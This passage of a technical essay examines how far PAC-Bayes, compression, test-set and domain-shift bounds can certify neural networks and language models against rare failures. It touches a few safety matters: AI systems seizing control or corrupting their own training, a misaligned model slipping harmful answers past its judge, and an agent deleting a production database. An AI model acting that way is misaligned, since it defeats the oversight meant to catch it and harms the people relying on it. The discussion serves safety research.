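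They first trained each network in the usual way. They then replaced every weight with a Gaussian distribution and adjusted the means and variances by gradient descent to minimise the PAC-Bayes bound. They centred the prior on the random initial weights, which added less to the bound than centring it on zero.

The bounds ranged from 16% to 22%, while the randomised networks misclassified about 3% of test images. For the network with 471,000 parameters and a single hidden layer, the divergence was 5,144 nats, or about 7,400 bits, which is less than a sixtieth of a bit per parameter. The formula above would give a bound of 24% for this network, but Dziugaite and Roy got 16.1% from a sharper version that improves the bound most when there are few training errors. When they trained the same architecture on random labels, the divergence rose to about 201,000 nats and the bound correctly became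 vacuous.

These bounds cover only the randomised versions of the networks, which may give two different answers to the same image. The networks that ordinary training had produced misclassified only 1.3% to 1.8% of test images, but the bounds don't apply to them. A majority vote over many draws removes the randomness, but its risk can be up to twice the average risk, because at least half the draws are wrong wherever the vote is wrong. The bound therefore doubles, which takes the 16.1% network to about 32%.

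### From digits to photographs

*Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* (Zhou, Veitch and colleagues, 2018) builds on existing compression methods, which delete many of a trained network's weights and round the rest to a few shared values. It adds random noise to the remaining weights, because a network that tolerates noise needs a less exact description. The resulting bound on ImageNet error is 96.5%, slightly better than guessing. The paper also proves that the more a training method overfits, the less its networks can be compressed.

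Pérez-Ortiz, Rivasplata and colleagues (2020), in *Tighter risk certificates for neural networks*, returned to randomised networks and trained them by minimising improved PAC-Bayes bounds.

Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, made the network compressible from the start. They picked a limited number of random directions in the space of all weights and let training move only along those. A shared random seed can regenerate the starting point and the directions, so the compressed file only has to store the distance moved along each direction. They rounded these distances to a few levels, which they also learned during training, and gave shorter codes to the more common levels. Their bounds apply to this rounded network. Harder tasks need more directions and therefore a longer file.

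The table gives the error bounds, in per cent, that Lotfi and colleagues compiled. All the priors were fixed before the data was seen. Fashion-MNIST consists of small pictures of clothing, and CIFAR100 is like CIFAR10 but with 100 classes.

| Dataset | Guessing | Zhou and colleagues | Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues | Lotfi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ten digits | 90 | 46 | 21.7 | 11.6 |
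| Fashion-MNIST | 90 | 91.6 | 49.1 | 32.8 |
| CIFAR10 | 90 | 100 | 90.0 | 58.2 |
| CIFAR100 | 99 | 100 | 100 | 94.6 |
| ImageNet | 99.9 | 96.5 | – | 93.5 |

The bounds have improved, but they are still far above the error rates of working classifiers. On CIFAR10, the small Inception network in the random-label experiment had a test error of 14.3%, about a quarter of the best bound in the table.

### Priors learned from data

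Bounds can be much smaller if the prior depends on part of the data. The company could train a network on half its messages, centre the prior on the result, and compute the bound from the other half. The bound is still valid because the second half did not influence the prior. The final network is close to the prior, so the divergence is small. With such priors, Lotfi and colleagues' bounds fall to 1.4% on MNIST, 16.6% on CIFAR10 and 40.9% on ImageNet.

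But the second half of the data can also serve as a test set for the network at the centre of the prior. Lotfi and colleagues tried this by stopping after the first stage of training and applying Hoeffding's inequality to the remaining images. The resulting bounds were at least as good as earlier PAC-Bayes bounds with data-dependent priors. The second stage of training had therefore done little to improve the bounds.

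*Some theoretical improvements on the tightness of PAC-Bayes risk certificates* (2025), itself a PAC-Bayes paper, makes the same criticism. It describes the approach on CIFAR10 as equivalent to an ordinary train-test split with PAC-Bayes methods added. It also concedes that the best PAC-Bayes bounds for neural networks are much weaker than estimates from such a split.

### Language models

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token. The usual loss is log₂(1/p) bits, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. This loss has no upper limit, so Hoeffding's inequality doesn't apply to it directly. In 2024, Lotfi and colleagues gave it a limit by mixing the model's predictions with a small share of uniform guessing. They combined their random directions with a low-rank adapter, a small set of trainable numbers that modifies a much larger network,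 and obtained non-vacuous bounds for language models. A follow-up treated single tokens as data points to extend the bounds to larger models.

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs*, object that this compression makes the language model substantially worse. They leave the weights unchanged and instead simplify the activations, the numbers passed between layers. A second network, called a sparse autoencoder, rewrites the activations at one layer as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. The bound includes a penalty for the choice of which dictionary features to keep and a term for the difference in loss between the original and simplified models.

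For GPT-2 Small, with 124 million parameters, the bound is 14.84 bits per token, compared with 15.62 for uniform guessing. For Gemma-2B, with about 2 billion, it is 13.60 bits, compared with 17.97. Both bounds hold with 95% confidence and use 70,000 sequences of 32 tokens from ordinary web text. The GPT-2 bound guarantees little, because a loss of 14.84 bits corresponds to giving the correct token a probability of about 1 in 29,000, compared with 1 in 50,000 for guessing. The simplified model's measured loss was 7.37 bits, or about 1 in 165. These losses are for predictions mixed half and half with uniform guessing, so the bound doesn't quite apply to the original model.

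Almost 7 of the 14.84 bits come from the term for choosing features. The dictionary has 24,576 features, and the bound keeps 24,399 of them. The term's formula counts more possible selections than the dictionary has subsets. An exact count would reduce the term to about 1.4 bits and the whole bound to about 9.3 bits.

Even that would be worse than a test-set bound. Neither the model nor the autoencoder was trained on the 70,000 sequences, so they are a test set. Hoeffding's inequality adds less than 0.1 bits to the model's own loss on them, which gives a bound below 8 bits. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal acknowledge that this would be tighter, but they want a bound that relates generalisation to the model's internal structure.

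### Prompts and small adapters

Adapting an existing language model may involve changing very little, which keeps the bound's complexity penalty small. In *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025) kept Gemini 2.0 Flash fixed and searched only for a prompt that makes it detect hate speech in online comments. Their prior is the probability that a language model assigns to the prompt's wording, so natural wording has a small penalty. The prompt "Is this hate speech?" gave the best bound, with a penalty of about 25 bits. Its error was 13.1% on 160 training comments and 11.2% on test comments, and the bound on its error was 46.8% at 90% confidence.

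A search that ignored the bound found a much longer prompt that listed grounds for prejudice, such as race and religion. Its training error was lower (8.7%), but its test error was higher (14.1%) and its bound was vacuous (163%). Preferring short, natural prompts seems to help here, but as a certificate, a bound of 46.8% is barely better than a coin toss. If 160 fresh comments had given the same 13.1% error rate, the test-set bound would have been 22%.

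*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu, Alur and Kang, 2026) gives bounds much closer to the measured performance. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks each answer and rewards the correct ones. Zhu and colleagues used Qwen3.5-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, and tested it on mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries. They trained a "teacher" with a normal adapter, then trained a "student" to imitate it using an adapter of only 3,984 numbers, and rounded each of those numbers to one of five levels.

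The student's adapter takes between 3,426 and 7,987 bits, which is less than a kilobyte. The original 4 billion parameters add nothing to this size because they were fixed beforehand. The bounds are lower limits on accuracy that hold with 95% confidence, and they lie 6 to 11 percentage points below the student's measured accuracy.

For mathematics, the training set has 456,285 problems and the adapter takes 7,726 bits, which makes the main term of the bound 7.7 percentage points. The bound adds 1 point for the randomness of the model's answers, with 64 answers per problem, and 2.2 points because training accuracy is measured on a sample of 4,096 problems. The total is about 11 points. For database queries, the total is only 6 points because there are 2.5 million training examples.

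Zhu and colleagues also give a bound for fresh data that does not depend on the adapter's size. With 4,096 fresh problems and 64 answers to each, its allowance is 2.4 points. Fewer than one per cent as many problems would therefore give a much tighter bound than the training set does, provided the company kept them out of training. The fresh problems could also certify the teacher. In three of the domains, switching to the compressed student lowered accuracy by 6 to 11 points, and a company seeking a guarantee would need to accept that loss only if it used the training-set bound.

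Both results assume that the task data did not influence the language model. If Qwen's developers had trained it on some of the same mathematics problems, its weights would depend on the data and the prior would no longer be fixed in advance. Such overlap is hard to rule out for public datasets, and it would also invalidate a test on those problems.

### Certifying the network people actually use

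A company that certifies a compressed filter but deploys the original has no guarantee for the filter it deploys. Than and Phan (2025) tried to provide one with a bound that divides the input space into regions and applies to unmodified trained networks. In *Bound to Disagree*, Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026) recomputed this bound for two networks of their own and got upper limits on error of 86.6% on MNIST and 90.6% on CIFAR10. Both are close to the 90% error of random guessing. A norm-based bound for the same CIFAR10 network was about 4 × 10²¹%.

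Bazinet and colleagues instead certify a surrogate, a second network that is easier to bound, and measure how often it disagrees with the target network. If the target is wrong, either the surrogate is wrong too or the two disagree. The target's risk is therefore at most the surrogate's risk plus the rate of disagreement. Disagreement is easy to measure because it requires fresh inputs but no labels. The target can have any architecture and be trained by any method.

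The table shows their bounds for the target networks, at 99% confidence. The targets' measured test errors were 0.5% on MNIST and 5.8% on CIFAR10.

| How the surrogate gets its own bound | MNIST | CIFAR10 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on a random subset, tested on the rest | 1.8% | 17.4% |
| Compressed adapter | 3.5% | 35.1% |
| PAC-Bayes | 4.8% | 28.1% |
| Trained on a few selected examples | 3.9% | 57.1% |

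The best bounds in the table are ordinary test-set bounds on surrogates. Most of the quality of the compressed CIFAR10 surrogate also comes from held-out data. Bazinet and colleagues first trained it on half the training images, then added an adapter that takes only about 30 bytes and hardly improves it.

The method also counts some mistakes twice. An image that the surrogate gets wrong and the target gets right adds to both the surrogate's error and the disagreement. The compressed CIFAR10 surrogate had a test error of 15%, so it must disagree with the target on at least about 9% of images. The bound therefore can't be much below 24%, however much data there is. To avoid this, the surrogate would have to be about as accurate as the target.

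Bazinet and colleagues set aside about 9,000 CIFAR10 images to measure disagreement. With labels, those images would have given the target a test-set bound of about 7.4%. The new method is therefore most useful when labels are expensive, as they would be if experts had to judge each message.

Measuring disagreement is also useful without a surrogate that has its own bound. Companies often test a model at full precision and then deploy a version with coarsely rounded weights to save memory. Bazinet and colleagues compared two language models that classify product reviews, DistilBERT and GPT-2, with versions stored at 4 bits per weight. For each model, the best 4-bit version had a risk at most about 2 percentage points above the original's. A company could add that difference to the original's test-set bound to bound the risk of the version it deploys.

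### Verifying the training process

Stability bounds apply to the original network, and *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* uses formal verification to compute them. At each training step, the method finds an interval for every weight that contains any value the weight could have reached if up to a given number of training examples had been replaced. It then calculates how much the loss could vary across those intervals. A further theorem extends the result from the observed training set to other training sets that might have been drawn.

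The experiments include small networks and classifiers built on top of language models. The bounds were orders of magnitude tighter than earlier stability bounds that are also mathematically sound. However, the intervals widen as a network gets deeper or trains for longer, which can make the bounds vacuous.

The main theorem also bounds the expected gap, which is an average over all the training sets the company might have drawn. Suppose a training method produces a gap of zero for 95 out of 100 training sets and a gap of 40 points for the other five. Its expected gap is 2 points, but a company with one of the bad training sets has a filter that is 40 points worse than it looks. The paper sketches a looser bound on the gap of the actual trained network.

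### Explaining is not certifying

Test-set bounds are so much tighter that the newer bounds are useful mainly for what they explain. Lotfi and colleagues argue that compressibility alone explains much of how neural networks generalise. When they shuffled the pixels of the training images, which destroys the patterns that image networks rely on, the networks became harder to compress and the bound got worse. The bound improved when they started from a network already trained on other images, and when they used an architecture that treats rotated images alike on data containing rotated digits.

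Andrew Gordon Wilson, who co-wrote that paper, argues more generally in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) that overparameterisation, benign overfitting and double descent are not peculiar to neural networks, and that PAC-Bayes and the bound for weighted classes already account for them. On this view, a model class can be arbitrarily flexible, provided the learner has a soft preference for simple members that fit the data. This also accounts for random labels, which the network can fit, but only with a long description for which the bound is rightly vacuous.

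Zhang and Louis doubt that a tight bound explains why a network generalises. The compressed networks behind the tightest bounds make many errors on the training data, whereas ordinary training brings that error close to zero. They think such a bound may reflect the compression scheme more than the reason the original network generalises. They also think a good measure should reflect how the learning problem changes with more data, but in their tests the divergence between posterior and prior stayed almost flat as the training set grew.

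A bound meant to explain generalisation has to meet a different standard from one meant to certify a network. Zhou and colleagues describe their 96.5% error bound on ImageNet as qualitative evidence that compressibility matters, not as an estimate of the error, and it can succeed for that purpose. A certifier needs a small bound for the deployed network and has no reason to object if it comes from held-out data. Lotfi and colleagues prefer their 58.2% bound on CIFAR10 to their 16.6% one as an explanation, because the smaller bound is low mostly due to a prior that had already learned the task. A certifier would choose the 16.6% bound, or use neither and test the network.

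## Would a tight bound be small enough to rule out rare failures?

Suppose the certifier tests the filter on fresh data under ideal conditions: messages in use come from the same distribution as the test messages, the trials are independent, and reviewers label everything correctly. If the filter makes no mistakes in n trials, the test-set bound limits its failure rate to ln(1/δ)/n, which is about 3/n at 95% confidence.

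The table shows how many trials without a failure it takes to establish a given failure rate, and how many failures a day that rate would produce at a billion daily uses.

| Failure rate | Clean trials needed | Failures a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 1,000 |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 1 |

Language models already receive billions of queries a day, according to Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. A system that fails once in a million uses would fail about a thousand times a day for every billion queries it receives daily.

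A filter with a failure rate of 3/n still has a 5% chance of getting through n trials without a failure, so no analysis of such a record can give an upper limit below 3/n at 95% confidence. A single failure raises the limit to about 4.7/n. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) tests language models on templates of mathematics problems. Models with no failures at an evaluation size of one million still had an upper limit of 5.3 in a million, which is above 3 in a million because the paper uses a higher confidence level. To show at 95% confidence that a filter's failure rate is at most one in a billion, a reviewer who labelled a message every ten seconds without a break would need about 950 years, even if the filter never failed.

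### Why training data can't do better

For a filter that makes no training mistakes, the finite-class bound is the test-set bound plus a term that accounts for choosing the filter, so it is always larger. Even the bounds of Zhu and colleagues, which came unusually close to a language model's measured accuracy, left a gap of at least 6 percentage points, or 60 million times a failure rate of one in a billion.

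Without further assumptions, a better proof could not lower a 95%-confidence bound much below 3/n, where n is the number of training messages. Suppose one unusual phrasing makes up a share p of all messages, with p a little below 3/n. The chance that the training data don't contain it is then more than 5%. Without it, the data look the same whether the phrasing is a weapon request or a joke, so training produces the same filter either way. If that filter lets the phrasing through and it is a weapon request, the risk is at least p, and the bound must allow for this case. An assumption about how unseen phrasings relate to familiar ones could lower the bound, but the training data can't confirm that assumption for phrasings they don't contain.

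### The argument from aircraft software

Software engineers faced the same problem decades ago. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a system that must have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. On average, such a system runs for about 10 billion hours before it fails, so waiting for a single failure would take 1.14 million years with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

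Fixing bugs during testing doesn't help enough. Butler and Finelli extrapolated the trend from a program whose failure rate fell with each bug that programmers removed. The programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years of testing. Bugs that cause frequent failures show up first, so each later bug takes longer to find, and fixing it improves the program less.

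Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached the same conclusion with a Bayesian analysis, which updates an observer's prior belief on the evidence. An observer with no prior opinion who has watched a program run perfectly for t hours should give even odds that it will run perfectly for another t. Even odds on a billion hours without failure would therefore require having already watched a billion. They also defend such strict requirements, because at one catastrophic failure per billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft still has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and the system is probably one of many on board.

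Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that testers can run much faster than they operate in service. Language models partly fit this, since a company can run thousands of copies at once, and three billion trials is only three days of use at a billion a day. Judging the answers is the slow step, and Butler and Finelli noted that checking an output often takes longer than producing it.

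In *Towards Probability-based Safety Verification of Systems with Components from Machine Learning*, Kaindl and Kramer (2020) propose using generalisation bounds in this kind of safety analysis. An engineer would bound the error of a learned component, calculate how much that error contributes to each hazard, and compare the total with a tolerable hazard rate. If the bound was too large, the engineer would add training data and try again. Kaindl and Kramer describe this as a vision and give no worked case. By the argument above, a component that had to meet an error rate of one in a billion would need billions of examples before the bound was small enough.

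Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, notes that the ideal conditions are also harder to meet for language models, because messages within a conversation depend on one another and a change to the model can invalidate its record. Zhao also warns against treating a search for faults as a measurement of reliability. Removing 100 faults that each cause a failure once in 5,000 years prevents 0.02 failures a year, while removing one that causes a failure every five years prevents ten times as many.

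### Can prior evidence or redundancy reduce the testing?

One reply is that nobody starts from ignorance, because engineers know how a system was built and how similar ones performed. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) studies how to reason cautiously from an expert's stated confidence. Suppose an expert is 99% sure that a system's failure rate is at most one in a billion. On the most pessimistic reading, there is a 1% chance that the system always fails, so the chance of failure on the next use is about 1%.

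Testing quickly rules out a system that always fails. After n clean trials, the worst remaining possibility is a failure rate of about 1/n, which adds only about 0.004/n to the chance of failure on the next use. After 3.7 million clean trials, the total chance of failure on the next use is two in a billion. An observer with no prior opinion would need about 500 million trials to reach the same figure, so the expert's belief reduces the testing needed by more than 99%.

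The 99% is hard to justify. Littlewood and Strigini consider a development method that has succeeded in every earlier project. If we know nothing else about the method, the chance that it succeeds again after n successes is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes give 92%, and reaching 99% takes 98 projects, each shown to meet the same extreme standard. They conclude that to be confident of very high reliability after a feasible test, an observer must be nearly that confident before it.

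Redundancy could make failures much rarer, but testing can't establish the independence this relies on. Suppose three separately written programs vote on each output, and each fails on one input in a million, a rate that is feasible to test. If their failures are independent, two or more fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. Butler and Finelli give the example of versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If these failures were independent, there would be about three joint failures in 10 billion hours. If the true rate were one in 10 million hours, over 300 times higher, a century of testing would most likely reveal none.

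When Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are harder than others for everyone. Filters trained on the same messages also share another weakness, because the same phrasings are missing from their training data.

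Littlewood and Strigini advise designing the system around the software so that the software doesn't need such extreme reliability. They cite guidelines for British nuclear plants, under which safety analysts could never assume that critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands.

### Estimating failures too rare to sample

Testers can take a shortcut with language models that they could not take with aircraft software, because anyone with a model's weights can calculate the probability of any particular answer. Importance sampling uses these probabilities to estimate how often a model gives rare answers. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to some prompt once in a million tries, and an altered copy does so once in ten. The tester samples from the copy and counts each harmful answer as only 1/100,000 of an answer, because the original was 100,000 times less likely to give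 it. A thousand samples from the copy contain about 100 harmful answers, enough to estimate a probability that would take millions of ordinary samples to estimate.

Angell and colleagues made such copies by pushing a model's internal activations towards harmful answers. They first showed that testing one answer per request can miss harmful behaviour. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it gave one answer to each, choosing the most likely token at every step. When they drew 10,000 random answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests. Importance sampling matched brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. But the estimates were very sensitive to wording. Rephrasing one request to Phi-4 raised the estimated probability of a harmful answer from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in a thousand.

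Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, altered the model's weights instead, and estimated the probability of events as rare as one in a billion on two models with up to 2.6 billion parameters. For the rarest events in the setting that was easiest to check, their method was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling. But with 128 samples per estimate on the smaller model, about one in twenty estimates was wrong by a factor of 16 or more. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample from the unaltered model and repeatedly shift effort to unfinished answers that seem likely to turn harmful.

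These methods produce estimates, not upper bounds. If the altered copy rarely fails in one of the ways the original does, most runs will miss that kind of failure and underestimate the probability of failure. The calculation also holds the prompt fixed. To reweight prompts in the same way, a tester would need to know how likely users are to type each one, and there is no known formula for that.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, avoided this problem by defining artificial distributions of inputs, such as random strings of tokens from Python code. They estimated how often small models with one to four layers would predict particular next tokens whose probabilities were between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They allowed each method 65,536 runs of the model and checked the estimates against about 4.3 billion random samples. Importance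 sampling did best. Activation extrapolation, which fits a distribution to the model's internal values and estimates the probability from its tail, did less well but still beat plain sampling.

Wu and Hilton remain interested in extrapolation because importance sampling has to find inputs that cause the failure. A model might fail only on inputs as hard to find as one that makes a cryptographic hash function produce a given output. No search would find that input, but the probability of the output is easy to estimate by treating the function as random. Estimating a model's failure probability in a similar way, however, requires assuming that different parts of the model's activity are independent. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) notes that removing correlations doesn't guarantee independence, and finds that the resulting errors mainly made rare events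 look too likely.

Other methods work without access to the weights. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) raise the threshold for severity in steps. If a tenth of prompts pass the first threshold, a tenth of those pass the second, and so on for six steps, the probability of passing all six is one in a million. They used this method to estimate how often GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 produce extremely long answers. They drew the prompts from an artificial distribution and warn against reading the results as rates in actual use.

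In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI took real users' conversations with an earlier model and had a new model write the next reply. Their forecasts of misbehaviour were generally within a factor of two to five of the rate after release, although one was 21 times too low. They set the threshold for detecting a new kind of misbehaviour at about 0.003%, which would be 30,000 cases a day at a billion uses a day. This method therefore can't detect failures nearly as rare as one in a billion, and the methods that reach that rate depend on artificial inputs or a fixed prompt.

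### A bound covers only the harms that someone defined

All these figures count failures, so someone has to define failure beforehand. Two filters have the same average loss if, per million messages, one makes 1,000 mistakes with a loss of 1 each and the other makes one mistake with a loss of 1,000. A bound on average loss can't distinguish them. Giving severe harms a larger loss loosens the bound, as it did for the fire alarm. Suppose one harm has a million times the loss of an ordinary mistake. After 50,000 clean trials it could still occur at a rate of 3 in 50,000, so the bound on average loss is equivalent to 60 ordinary mistakes per message.

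If the loss omits a harm, the theorem doesn't cover it. A company whose reviewers look only for weapon requests learns nothing about messages from someone trying to track down a former partner. If reviewers miss half of all failures at random, the true limit is twice the calculated one. If they never recognise one kind of failure, no number of clean trials will reveal it. Williams and colleagues therefore audit the simulated replies for new kinds of misbehaviour before estimating any rates, since an automated grader needs a description of each kind before it can count cases. Angell and colleagues add that a capable enough misaligned model could produce harmful answers that its judge doesn't detect.

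### When an average is enough

In many uses, a small average error is enough. Christiano (2021), in *Low-stakes alignment*, calls a situation low-stakes if we care very little about any small number of decisions. We then care only about average behaviour over periods much longer than the time needed to collect new data and retrain the system. A spam filter is a good example, because users can retrieve a misplaced message and their corrections become training data.

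Christiano's formal version considers T decisions, each causing a loss of at most ρ, and a delay of k decisions before the system can learn from new data. The goal is to keep the total loss, compared with a system that behaves as intended, to at most order ρk√T. The average loss per decision is then at most order ρk/√T, which shrinks as the system keeps running. With a delay of 1,000 decisions, and ignoring constants, this bound on the average is a tenth of ρ after 100 million decisions and a hundredth of ρ after 10 billion.

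Theorists have proved results of this kind for convex losses, where every local minimum is also a global one. Christiano expects something similar for neural networks but has no proof. The argument also assumes that AI systems can't quickly corrupt their own training or seize control from people. Even if each decision has low stakes, many such decisions can still be unsafe together. Christiano describes a world that deteriorates "in a thousand tiny pieces", none of which people understand.

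If one failure is irrecoverable, ρ is as large as everything at stake, and the formula gives no useful guarantee. Yang and colleagues mention an AI agent that deletes a production database or carries out an irreversible financial transaction. For such harms, the relevant quantity is the chance of even one failure in N uses, which is about N times the failure rate when that product is small. To keep the chance below 1% over a billion uses, the rate must be below one in 100 billion. Showing this by testing takes about 300 billion trials without a failure, or 300 for every use the guarantee covers.

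The company's filter sometimes blocks harmless requests and sometimes misses dangerous ones. If it blocks a student's chemistry question, the student can appeal and the company can retrain the filter, so it is reasonable to guarantee an average rate of false alarms. But retraining can't undo an attack that results from a missed request.

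## What is left of the guarantee when the inputs change?

Even a guarantee about the average rate depends on the mix of messages staying the same. Suppose users swap some letters for digits in one message in a thousand, and the filter gets all of those messages wrong and every other message right. Its error rate is 0.1%. If more users learn that the trick works and half of all messages come to use it, the error rate rises to 50%, although the filter has not changed.

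A test on 50,000 fresh messages before the change would have given a bound of about 0.8% at 99% confidence. That bound still holds for the old stream of messages, which the company no longer receives.

### Where the proofs use the assumption

If the examples depend on one another, the theorems may not hold. If only the distribution changes, the theorems still hold for the old distribution but no longer limit the error rate when the model is in use.

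In the test-set bound, the expected test error rate equals the risk in use only if the filter is as likely to misclassify a test message as a future one. The VC proof introduces a hypothetical second sample and relies on every split of the 2n messages into two halves being equally likely. If the second half comes from the later stream, nearly all the messages with swapped letters will be in it, and the proof can no longer treat such an uneven split as improbable. The margin and PAC-Bayes bounds rely on similar steps. Choosing a smaller δ doesn't help, because δ only bounds the probability of an unlucky draw from the old distribution.

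### Two bounds for a known change

If we know how much the inputs have changed, we can correct the bound. Assume for now that the right answer for each input stays the same and only the frequencies of the inputs change, which theorists call covariate shift. Then

new risk ≤ old risk + total variation distance,

new risk ≤ old risk × largest density ratio.

The total variation distance is the largest difference between any set of inputs' probability in training and its probability in use. The inputs that the filter gets wrong are one such set, so their probability can't rise by more than this distance. An input's density ratio is its probability density in use divided by its density in training. If this ratio is at most 500 for every input, the probability of the inputs that the filter gets wrong can't rise more than 500-fold. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020)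 proves both inequalities for the inputs that a classifier refuses to answer, and the same proof works for the inputs it gets wrong.

In the example, the total variation distance is 49.9 percentage points and the largest density ratio is 500. Both bounds give exactly 50%, so neither can be improved without more information about the filter.

The density-ratio and total variation bounds differ greatly for rare failures. If a filter fails once in a million messages and no message becomes more than twice as common, the filter fails at most twice in a million. A total variation distance of one percentage point allows up to 10,000 extra failures in a million. But the density ratio is infinite if even one kind of message appears in use but never in training, while the total variation distance increases only by that kind's share of the new messages.

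Both quantities are hard to measure. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010) point out in *A theory of learning from different domains* that nobody can estimate the total variation distance accurately from finite samples of arbitrary distributions. The distance also tends to be large when inputs have many features. If the features are independent Gaussians and the mean of each shifts by a tenth of a standard deviation, the distance is 38 percentage points with 100 features and over 99.999 with 10,000. The density ratio for this shift has no upper limit. An operator who can restrict the conditions of use, as aviation rules require, may be able to keep the change in inputs small without measuring it, but the operator of a public chatbot can't choose what users write.

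If the correct labels change as well, the bound needs another term for how often the old and new labels differ. Tian (2024) gives a version for a classifier trained on the old data, which adds the usual VC term to the terms for changed inputs and labels. For a deep network, the VC term makes the bound vacuous even if the inputs and labels stay the same.

### A distance that depends on the model class

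Total variation distance counts every change in the inputs, including changes that could never affect the filter. Ben-David and Blitzer's paper replaces it with a distance that depends on the class of models:

new risk ≤ old risk + divergence + λ.

The divergence is the largest difference, over all pairs of classifiers in the class, between how often the two disagree on new inputs and how often they disagree on old ones. The last term, λ, is the smallest sum of old and new risk that a single classifier in the class can achieve. If λ is large, no classifier in the class does well on both kinds of input.

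The proof compares the company's filter with the classifier that achieves λ. As with the surrogates of Bazinet and colleagues, the filter's new risk is at most the other classifier's new risk plus the rate at which the two disagree on new messages. By the definition of the divergence, that rate is at most their rate of disagreement on old messages plus the divergence. They disagree on an old message only when one of them is wrong, so their rate of disagreement on old messages is at most the sum of their old risks. Combining these bounds gives the formula.

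The company can estimate the divergence without labelling any new messages. It marks old messages 0 and new ones 1, then looks for the pair of classifiers whose disagreements best separate the two groups. If no pair can separate them, the divergence is small. The estimate needs an allowance for sampling error, and the size of that allowance depends on the VC dimension. For the linear filter with 20 features and 50,000 unlabelled messages from each group, the allowance is already about 40 percentage points.

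The method fails for a deep network. In the random-label experiment, small Inception fitted arbitrary labels to 50,000 images. If we call a random half of those images "old" and the rest "new", the network can therefore learn to tell the halves apart perfectly. The estimated divergence is then 100 percentage points, the maximum, even though both halves come from the same distribution. The sampling allowance does show that this estimate is unreliable, because the allowance exceeds 1,800 points even at a VC dimension of 24,500, the minimum implied by the experiment.

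More unlabelled data would reduce the allowance, but a rich class also has a large true divergence whenever the inputs differ in any recognisable way. Next year's messages will mention events nobody has heard of yet. A network that can recognise those events can separate the new messages from the old, so the divergence is close to 100 points even if the events have nothing to do with weapons. Excess capacity therefore makes this bound useless too, although a richer class is more likely to contain a classifier that does well on both kinds of message, which would make λ smaller.

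In general, nobody can estimate λ without labels for the new inputs. Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, notes that some dependence on λ is unavoidable in the worst case, but removes a different term from the bound. This term is the lowest risk on old data of any classifier in the class, and it normally appears in the bound for a filter trained to minimise error. It disappears if the company instead trains the filter to disagree with each classifier in the class at most slightly more often than that classifier is wrong on old data. If the best classifier gets 2% of old messages wrong, the bound falls by 2 points, but it still includes the divergence and λ.

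### No learner can do without both assumptions

Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* that no training method can in general avoid these terms by studying the unlabelled new messages.

One of their constructions can be restated in terms of messages. Suppose a filter sees only a message's length, and each filter in the class flags everything below some length. Every training message is harmless and has an odd number of characters, while every new message has an even number. Any two filters disagree on a range of lengths that contains about as many odd numbers as even ones, so the divergence between the training messages and the new ones is tiny. But the new messages may all be harmless or all be dangerous, and the training data are the same in both cases. Any filter's error rates in the two cases add up to 100%, so in one of them it is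 wrong at least half the time.

The labelling rule never changes in this example, so the popular assumption of covariate shift holds, but it is almost no help because the rule also covers lengths that the training data lacked. The missing assumption is that λ is small. If all the even lengths are dangerous, no filter in the class does well on both kinds of message, so λ is large.

Another construction has a small λ but a large divergence, because all the new messages fall in a narrow range of lengths that held hardly any training messages. Two filters can therefore do almost equally well on the training messages and give opposite answers on every new one. In both constructions, however many examples the learner sees, there is a labelling rule for which its error is at least 50% with probability at least one half.

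A common remedy is to give old examples more weight if they resemble the new ones. In one of the paper's examples, this reweighting lowers the error on new inputs from 100% to zero, but in another, with nearly the same divergence and λ, it raises the error from zero to 100%.

It is reasonable to assume that danger doesn't depend on whether a message has an odd number of characters, and that similar messages usually deserve similar labels. This excludes the first example, but a learner may still need too much data under assumptions of this kind. Ben-David and Urner's *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* shows that even under very strong assumptions about how the old and new distributions relate, the total number of examples needed grows without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. In some settings, though, most of those examples can be unlabelled new inputs, which are easy to collect.

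### What the bounds come to on real networks

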